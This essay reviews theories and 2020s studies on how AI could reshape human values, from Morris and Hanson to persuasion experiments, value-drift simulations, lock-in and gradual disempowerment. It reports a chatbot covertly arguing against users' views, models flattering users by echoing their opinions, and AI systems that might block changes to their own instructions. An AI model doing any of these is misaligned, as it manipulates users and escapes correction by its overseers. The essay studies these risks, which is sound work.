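Foragers carry few possessions and can walk away from a bully, so hierarchy is hard to maintain. Farmers have to stay on their land, and those who accept a strict division of labour can produce more and raise bigger armies. Morris expects communities that accept this division to survive more often, until nearly every farming society does (Pitetti 2017, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*). Fossil fuels then favour societies that let individuals use their initiative.

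Morris's argument can support opposite predictions about AI. If a society's values depend on how much energy it uses, machines that use a lot of energy should continue the modern trend against hierarchy and violence. But Morris also argues that egalitarian societies have done well recently because they make good use of free people's work and ideas. If machines provide the work and ideas, a strict hierarchy might do just as well. Morris warns that our most cherished values may soon stop being useful.

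The environmental writer Brent Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, argues that social organization shapes values more than energy does. Venice and Athens developed fairly modern values in the age of farming. Morris credits the extra energy they gained through trade, but Ranalli thinks a simpler explanation is that merchants need personal initiative, social mobility and accountable law. Herders are also hard for Morris's theory to explain. They conquered farming societies from Egypt to China and ruled them as warriors, so people who lived off the same fields held quite different values. If Ranalli is right, who owns and directs AI will affect values more than how much energy it uses.

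Hanson accepts Morris's account of foragers and farmers but not of the industrial age. In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, he points out that industry has existed for fewer than a dozen generations, which leaves little time for selection. The same people changed their values as they grew wealthier, which looks more like a response to wealth than selection. Evidence that many adults changed their views of homosexuality supports him.

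Hanson expects a future economy of brain emulations, computer copies of particular people's brains that could do their jobs. The copies would compete until wages fell to subsistence level, and poverty would then reverse many modern values. Because the copies could run very fast, selection would also act over many generations in a short time. Nobody can yet copy a brain, but the argument about wages applies to ordinary people too. If AI made most people poor, Hanson and Inglehart would both expect older values to return.

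### Can anyone forecast values?

All these predictions look decades ahead, which raises the question of how well anyone can forecast values over even a few years. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) gave language models past results from the General Social Survey and asked them to predict later ones. The cleanest test used OpenAI's GPT-4o, because its training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey.

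The model received six past values for the share of Americans who say that same-sex relations are not wrong at all. The share rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. The model predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval of 66% to 72%. The actual share was 55%, so the prediction was 14 points too high, while a forecast of no change from 2021 would have been 7 points too high.

Acceptance fell among Democrats, Republicans and independents and in every age group. Among people under 30, it fell from 79% to 69%. Ghenis cautions that the survey had moved from home interviews to the internet, where people may answer more candidly. But Ghenis also reports that the 2022 and 2024 surveys were both mainly online, and acceptance fell from 61% to 55% between them, so the new method probably explains little of the fall.

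An older model seemed to do better when it forecast 16 opinions for 2024 from data up to 2010. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change, and it got the direction of change right for 15 of them. However, its training data ran to September 2021, so that data may have included most of the changes the model was supposed to predict.

GPT-4o is an old model, and six numbers are very little data, so its failure is weak evidence about what current models could do. It does show that extending a trend is risky, even one that has lasted for decades.

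Ghenis suggests forecasting what people would value under given conditions, such as abundance, rather than in a given year. In 2024, 67% of Americans in the richest quarter accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% in the poorest. Ghenis treats this 24-point gap as room for change if AI makes everyone rich, but the average across the four quarters is 56%, so raising everyone to the richest quarter's level would add only 11 points. The gap may also partly reflect the schooling and status that tend to come with wealth, and no technology can put everyone in the top quarter.

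### When the same value points both ways

Even if we correctly forecast people's values, we might not be able to predict what they would think of AI. Flanders and Nungsari studied this in 24 countries in *Conditional Values* (2026), using provisional data from the World Values Survey's eighth wave. Of the 33,803 people who judged whether AI was good or bad for humanity, 57% chose good.

Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by their other values and circumstances before looking at their views of AI. Approval ranged from 49% in one religious and socially conservative group to 62% in a secular, individualistic one, but it was about 60% in three other religious groups. Differences between the groups accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's judgements.

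Secular thinking may also have opposite effects in different groups. Among moderately secular people, those who relied less on religion and inherited duties were more favourable to AI. Among people who trusted institutions and joined many associations, the more secular ones seemed less favourable. This reversal is tentative because the effect of secular thinking did not differ significantly across the eleven groups in the main analysis. The belief that science makes the world better was the most reliable predictor of a favourable view, but it had no clear effect in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco taken together.

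Those four religious countries nevertheless had the highest average approval, at 66%, compared with 61% in ten more secular ones. This seems to fit Huntington's claim that a society can welcome new technology without adopting Western values. But about 18% of people in the religious countries had never heard of AI, compared with 6% in the secular ones. If those people are counted as not approving, the order reverses, with roughly 54% approving in the religious countries and 57% in the secular ones.

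Flanders and Nungsari also tested how well a statistical model could tell supporters from sceptics. When the model was trained on other people in the same countries, it could distinguish a supporter from a sceptic 77% of the time. For countries left out of the training data, the average was 65%, and for each of the four religious countries it was below 55%, hardly better than chance. If the relationships between values and opinions in Sweden don't hold in Egypt, they may not hold in an economy run by machines either.

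### Mapping possible values

Danaher proposes "axiological futurism", the systematic study of the values that future civilizations might hold and how they might move from one set to another. He doesn't forecast a single outcome. He compares the work to scenario planning, in which people prepare for several possible futures.

In his scheme, a society's values can change when people add or drop something they consider good, change their minds about who deserves moral concern, or rank the same goods differently. Caring less about diligence would be a change of ranking, while moral concern for AI systems would be an extension to new beings. World Values Survey questions are much better suited to detecting changes of ranking than extensions of moral concern.

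Danaher also sketches a model in which a society's values depend on the kind of intelligence it relies on most. Relying on individuals favours freedom and responsibility, while relying on groups favours solidarity. A society that left its problems to machines would value leisure, play and abundance, and its people would mainly be beneficiaries of the machines' work.

Danaher admits that the model is too simple. It leaves out ownership, and the owners of the machines might enjoy the leisure while demanding obedience from everyone else. The model is also hard to refute because it maps possibilities without predicting which one will come about. It is most useful for challenging people who assume that technology will change everything except what they care about.

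### Where the comparison with past modernization fails

AI could change the economy much faster than industry did. If conditions change in ten years and only new adults adopt new norms, the gap between norms and conditions reaches 92 points, compared with 75 if the change takes 30 years. Almost every adult would then live by norms made for a different economy, unless many of them changed their minds. The surveys contain no example of a whole society adjusting that quickly.

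A more basic difference is that industrialization moved people into new jobs, while AI might leave them without any. When countries in the surveys grew rich, people usually also got more schooling, more women earned wages, and workers gained some bargaining power. The values in those countries are therefore weak evidence of how a high income affects people whose work nobody needs.

There has not yet been a country where hardly anyone had to work, so we can't observe what people would value in one. Landed aristocrats and pensioners have lived without working, but other people worked for them, and most pensioners had jobs for decades. The citizens of Gulf oil states may come closest, since oil pays for much of their comfort, though millions of migrants do the building, cooking and cleaning. Comparing these citizens' values with those of equally rich people who earn their living could give a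 first hint of what happens when income no longer depends on work.

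## How AI systems could alter the passing on of values

Industrialization gave children teachers, newspapers and television to learn from as well as parents, but people still wrote the lessons and scripts. When a teenager asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to lie to her mother, no person has written the answer. Such answers could matter a great deal. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults in recent surveys use AI every day.

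In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues use the title term for culture that machines generate or pass on. They divide cultural evolution into variation (the range of ideas and habits in a population), transmission (how people learn them) and selection (which ones people adopt more often). They expect AI to affect all three, and the effects could work against one another.

### Variety, transmission and selection

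AI can add ideas that people would not have thought of. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The quality of professional players' moves had barely improved since 1950, but it rose suddenly after that match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also invented moves that neither people nor the program had played before. But Go has a clear winner, so AlphaGo's successor could play 4.9 million games against itself in three days and count its wins. No program can test millions of marriage customs this way. Chatbots also learn mostly by imitating what people have written, so they are more likely to recombine existing moral ideas than to discover new ones.

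A chatbot passes on values more like a teacher or a celebrity than a parent, because one model can answer millions of people. Vertical transmission weakens if children take more of their values from chatbots and fewer from their families. Chatbots could help or harm small cultures. A chatbot can teach a dying language to anyone who asks, but models perform poorly in languages with little training text, and a community that lets a model correct its writing may lose expressions the model does not recognize.

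People may also start to prefer AI for conversations they used to have with friends or relatives. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI once were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. But they chose immediately afterwards, so the preference may not have lasted.

Selection already depends heavily on machines, since recommendation systems determine which posts, songs and people users see. Chatbots are also subject to selection, because companies train them on people's ratings, which rewards answers that please. Brinkmann and colleagues note that language models tend to repeat users' views, so a devout user and an atheist might each hear their own opinions back. This would preserve differences between people even if everyone's chatbot had learned from the same texts.

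### How models picture cultural change

What people believe their compatriots think can affect their own views, as Inglehart argued about homosexuality, so it matters whether chatbots describe national opinion correctly. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) had four models estimate how people in 40 countries would answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, and compared the estimates with World Values Survey results from about 1999 to 2023. On their version of the map, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre.

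| Model | Average error in position | Years behind the latest survey | Share of change captured | Reversals reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 56% | 1 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 45% | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 58% | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 68% | 0 of 6 |

The models evidently contain a good deal of information about where countries stand. Their errors were 0.49 to 0.62 when the question named no country. When it named one, the errors ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors.

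The models were much worse at reproducing change. Every model understated how far values had moved in the ten countries that had shifted steadily in one direction (the table's fourth column). In four countries that had hardly changed, the models produced more movement than the surveys had found. Values in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. To count, a model's output had to turn sharply at the right survey and cover at least half the real distance. Telling the models which year to describe barely affected how well they matched the latest survey.

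The lag in years is less certain than it looks. A model can match an old survey but not a future one, so random errors can only make it seem outdated. With three or four surveys per country, a model that matched them at random would be about 1.2 surveys behind on average. The four models were 0.7 to 1.0 surveys behind, only a little better.

An outdated picture of a country can also make it look more modern than it is. Three of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed countries too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units. A young Thai who asks one of them what Thais think might therefore conclude that tolerance is more common than it is. However, the study tested only how models describe countries, and a chatbot may express quite different values when giving advice.

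### Can a conversation change someone's mind?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers reached some participants again five to ten months later. In this group, AI had initially moved opinions by 12.9 points and human persuaders by 7.3. At the follow-up, the effect of AI had shrunk to 1.9 points, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect.

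The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

These participants had agreed to a long discussion of policy, which is unusual in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more natural situation by building a chatbot with the usual features and having 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

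The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, the two effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The chatbot had found a chance to raise the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it come up. Even for people who received the arguments because of the campaign, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Users also found the campaigning chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

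This is fairly reassuring about secret campaigns on a single policy, but less so about values that could affect almost every answer, such as putting personal choice before family duty. A chatbot could express that priority whenever someone asks for advice about jobs, marriage or holidays.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of acts they had rated above 5 and a stricter view of those they had rated below 5. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later, they were 7.0 and 4.7.

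The chatbot therefore always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme answers tend to move anyway when people repeat a questionnaire. Ratings of the comparison scenarios, which people discussed with a neutral chatbot, averaged 5.4, so they had little room to move this way. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the follow-up included only 47 people, so the result needs repeating.

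Another experiment suggests that such changes can fade quickly. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) studied 554 people in Britain and followed up after two weeks. The conversations had the expected immediate effects, but the follow-up found no significant effect on how people saw refugees, though it could easily have missed a small one. On present evidence, one conversation can shift an opinion for weeks and occasionally months, but nobody has shown that it can change a value for life.

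### More uniform writing

AI could also make people more alike without arguing for anything. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) describes an experiment in which autocomplete suggestions led Indian participants to write more like Americans, in cultural content as well as style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which people's essays became more similar when they wrote with a language model. Ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another.

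Style seems to converge more readily than substance. In one analysis of 880,000 texts, writing became simpler and more uniform after people used language models, but its core content stayed the same. Similarity is also hard to measure. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that a common method, which turns texts into lists of numbers and compares them, responds to length before it responds to uniformity. If AI makes everyone's emails equally long, they may look more alike in meaning than they are.

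Uniform AI suggestions could eventually affect what people think, although people who share a style can still disagree about right and wrong. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI move from recalling their own ideas to judging the ones on the screen. Someone preparing a wedding speech might once have remembered what her grandmother said about marriage. With an AI-written paragraph in front of her, she only has to accept or reject it.

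### People and assistants that adapt to each other

A personal assistant that remembers its user could slow changes in values instead of causing them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people who each had such an assistant. In the model, V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's record of them and E for the values that best suit current conditions. At each step, leaving out the influence of other people and small random changes,

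change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V).

The assistant updates its record at rate λ and pulls the person towards that record with strength α. The person learns from experience at rate w. If conditions change at a steady pace, the person's values end up behind them by

(1 + α/λ) / w steps.

With Tomašev and colleagues' standard setting of w = 0.05, people without assistants lag by 20 steps. An assistant with α = λ = 0.1 doubles the lag to 40 steps, and raising α to 0.5 increases it to 120. If λ also rises to 0.5, the lag returns to 40. For example, a father may have told his assistant that he wanted his daughters to marry young. If the assistant's record is slow to change, he may keep getting advice based on that wish after he has begun to doubt it.

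The delay can also slow the change in conditions. If institutions follow public opinion at a rate of 0.05, conditions change at half the pace that outside forces alone would produce, or a third with the standard assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

Most of these results follow from the assumptions. In the equations, an assistant can only pull people back towards their earlier values, so more influence always means more delay. The standard α is twice as large as w, which makes the assistant a stronger influence than experience. Neither number comes from measurements of real users. The model also treats E as the right direction. If conditions rewarded persecution, someone who refused to join in would count as maladapted. Tomašev and colleagues accept that attachment to older values could protect people in such a case.

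Nobody in the simulation is born or dies, so it leaves out cohort replacement and the teaching of children, and applies only to changes within one generation.

The model helps separate how cultural differences are affected by an assistant's memory of its user and by the values its developer chose. In stable conditions, each assistant's record comes to match its user and no longer pulls the user toward different values, so personal assistants do not make groups more alike. When an extension of the model gives every assistant the same developer-chosen values, groups lose some of their distinctiveness. Real chatbots combine both influences, and their effect on diversity may depend on which is stronger.

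Simulations that replace the equations with conversations between language models would be more realistic, but the simulated people may not express the values they are assigned. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 simulated people values taken from World Values Survey respondents. More than half failed to express those values from the start, so any later change would begin from a population that didn't match the respondents.

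### Values that institutions freeze

A government or company might use AI to make its values permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make extremely stable institutions feasible. Such an institution could store an exact record of its values and have AI systems carry them out and prevent disruption.

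In the past, institutions became unstable when foreign powers intervened, leaders aged and died, or changes in technology or society favoured new values. A dictator's successors often had different ideas. AI officials would not age, so a ministry could follow its founder's instructions long after everyone who had known the founder was dead.

Such an institution could be feasible but unlikely, since its founders would first have to defeat their rivals. Even if it froze its own values, it might not freeze everyone else's. Chinese families and German Americans both kept some differences that their governments had tried to remove. AI could make indoctrination more effective, but it could also give people a clear opponent to resist. People who share Hanson's fear of cultural drift might welcome some permanence, to protect certain norms from further change.

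### A culture that stops serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that culture, along with the economy and the state, could keep changing but stop serving human interests. They argue that these systems have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. If AI replaces people as workers, artists and companions, ideas could spread even if they did not benefit the people who held them. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, because organizations that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that did not. The winners could then use their wealth to make public opinion more favourable to replacing people.

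*Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the starting point of this process, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It argues that social media has already changed elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014.

The fear may rest on too favorable a view of the past, since people in Nunn's model can follow harmful traditions for generations without AI. Human audiences also still decide what to watch and repeat, even if AI makes the films and writes the songs. Their choices offer only partial protection, because recommendation systems are often designed to hold attention, and people can spend hours on things they later regret.

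Some influence from AI might also be harmless. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* describes an AI that openly promotes its odd tastes, for instance by making people fond of symbols with red stripes. If people still enjoy talking to one another, it hardly matters that their symbols also suit the AI's tastes. A reader replied that an AI would be more of a problem if it wanted people to spend all their time on its projects.

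### What evidence would favour each

If institutions were locking in their values, their rules would stay the same while public opinion moved away from them, even after the people who wrote the rules had died. An early sign would be AI systems that can block changes to their own instructions, especially if a new government tried to change those instructions and failed. If elections and changes of leadership continued to alter how official AI systems behave, that would count against lock-in.

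According to the theory of gradual disempowerment, as AI produces more of a society's culture, the ideas that spread will become less closely connected with what people later judge to make their lives go well. Researchers could test this by comparing similar regions where AI companions or AI-made entertainment arrived at different times, and asking people years later whether they were glad of the values they had adopted. If most were glad, and could still abandon the values they regretted, the theory would look weaker. Rapid change in values would not be enough to support it, because British views of homosexuality changed enormously before chatbots were common.
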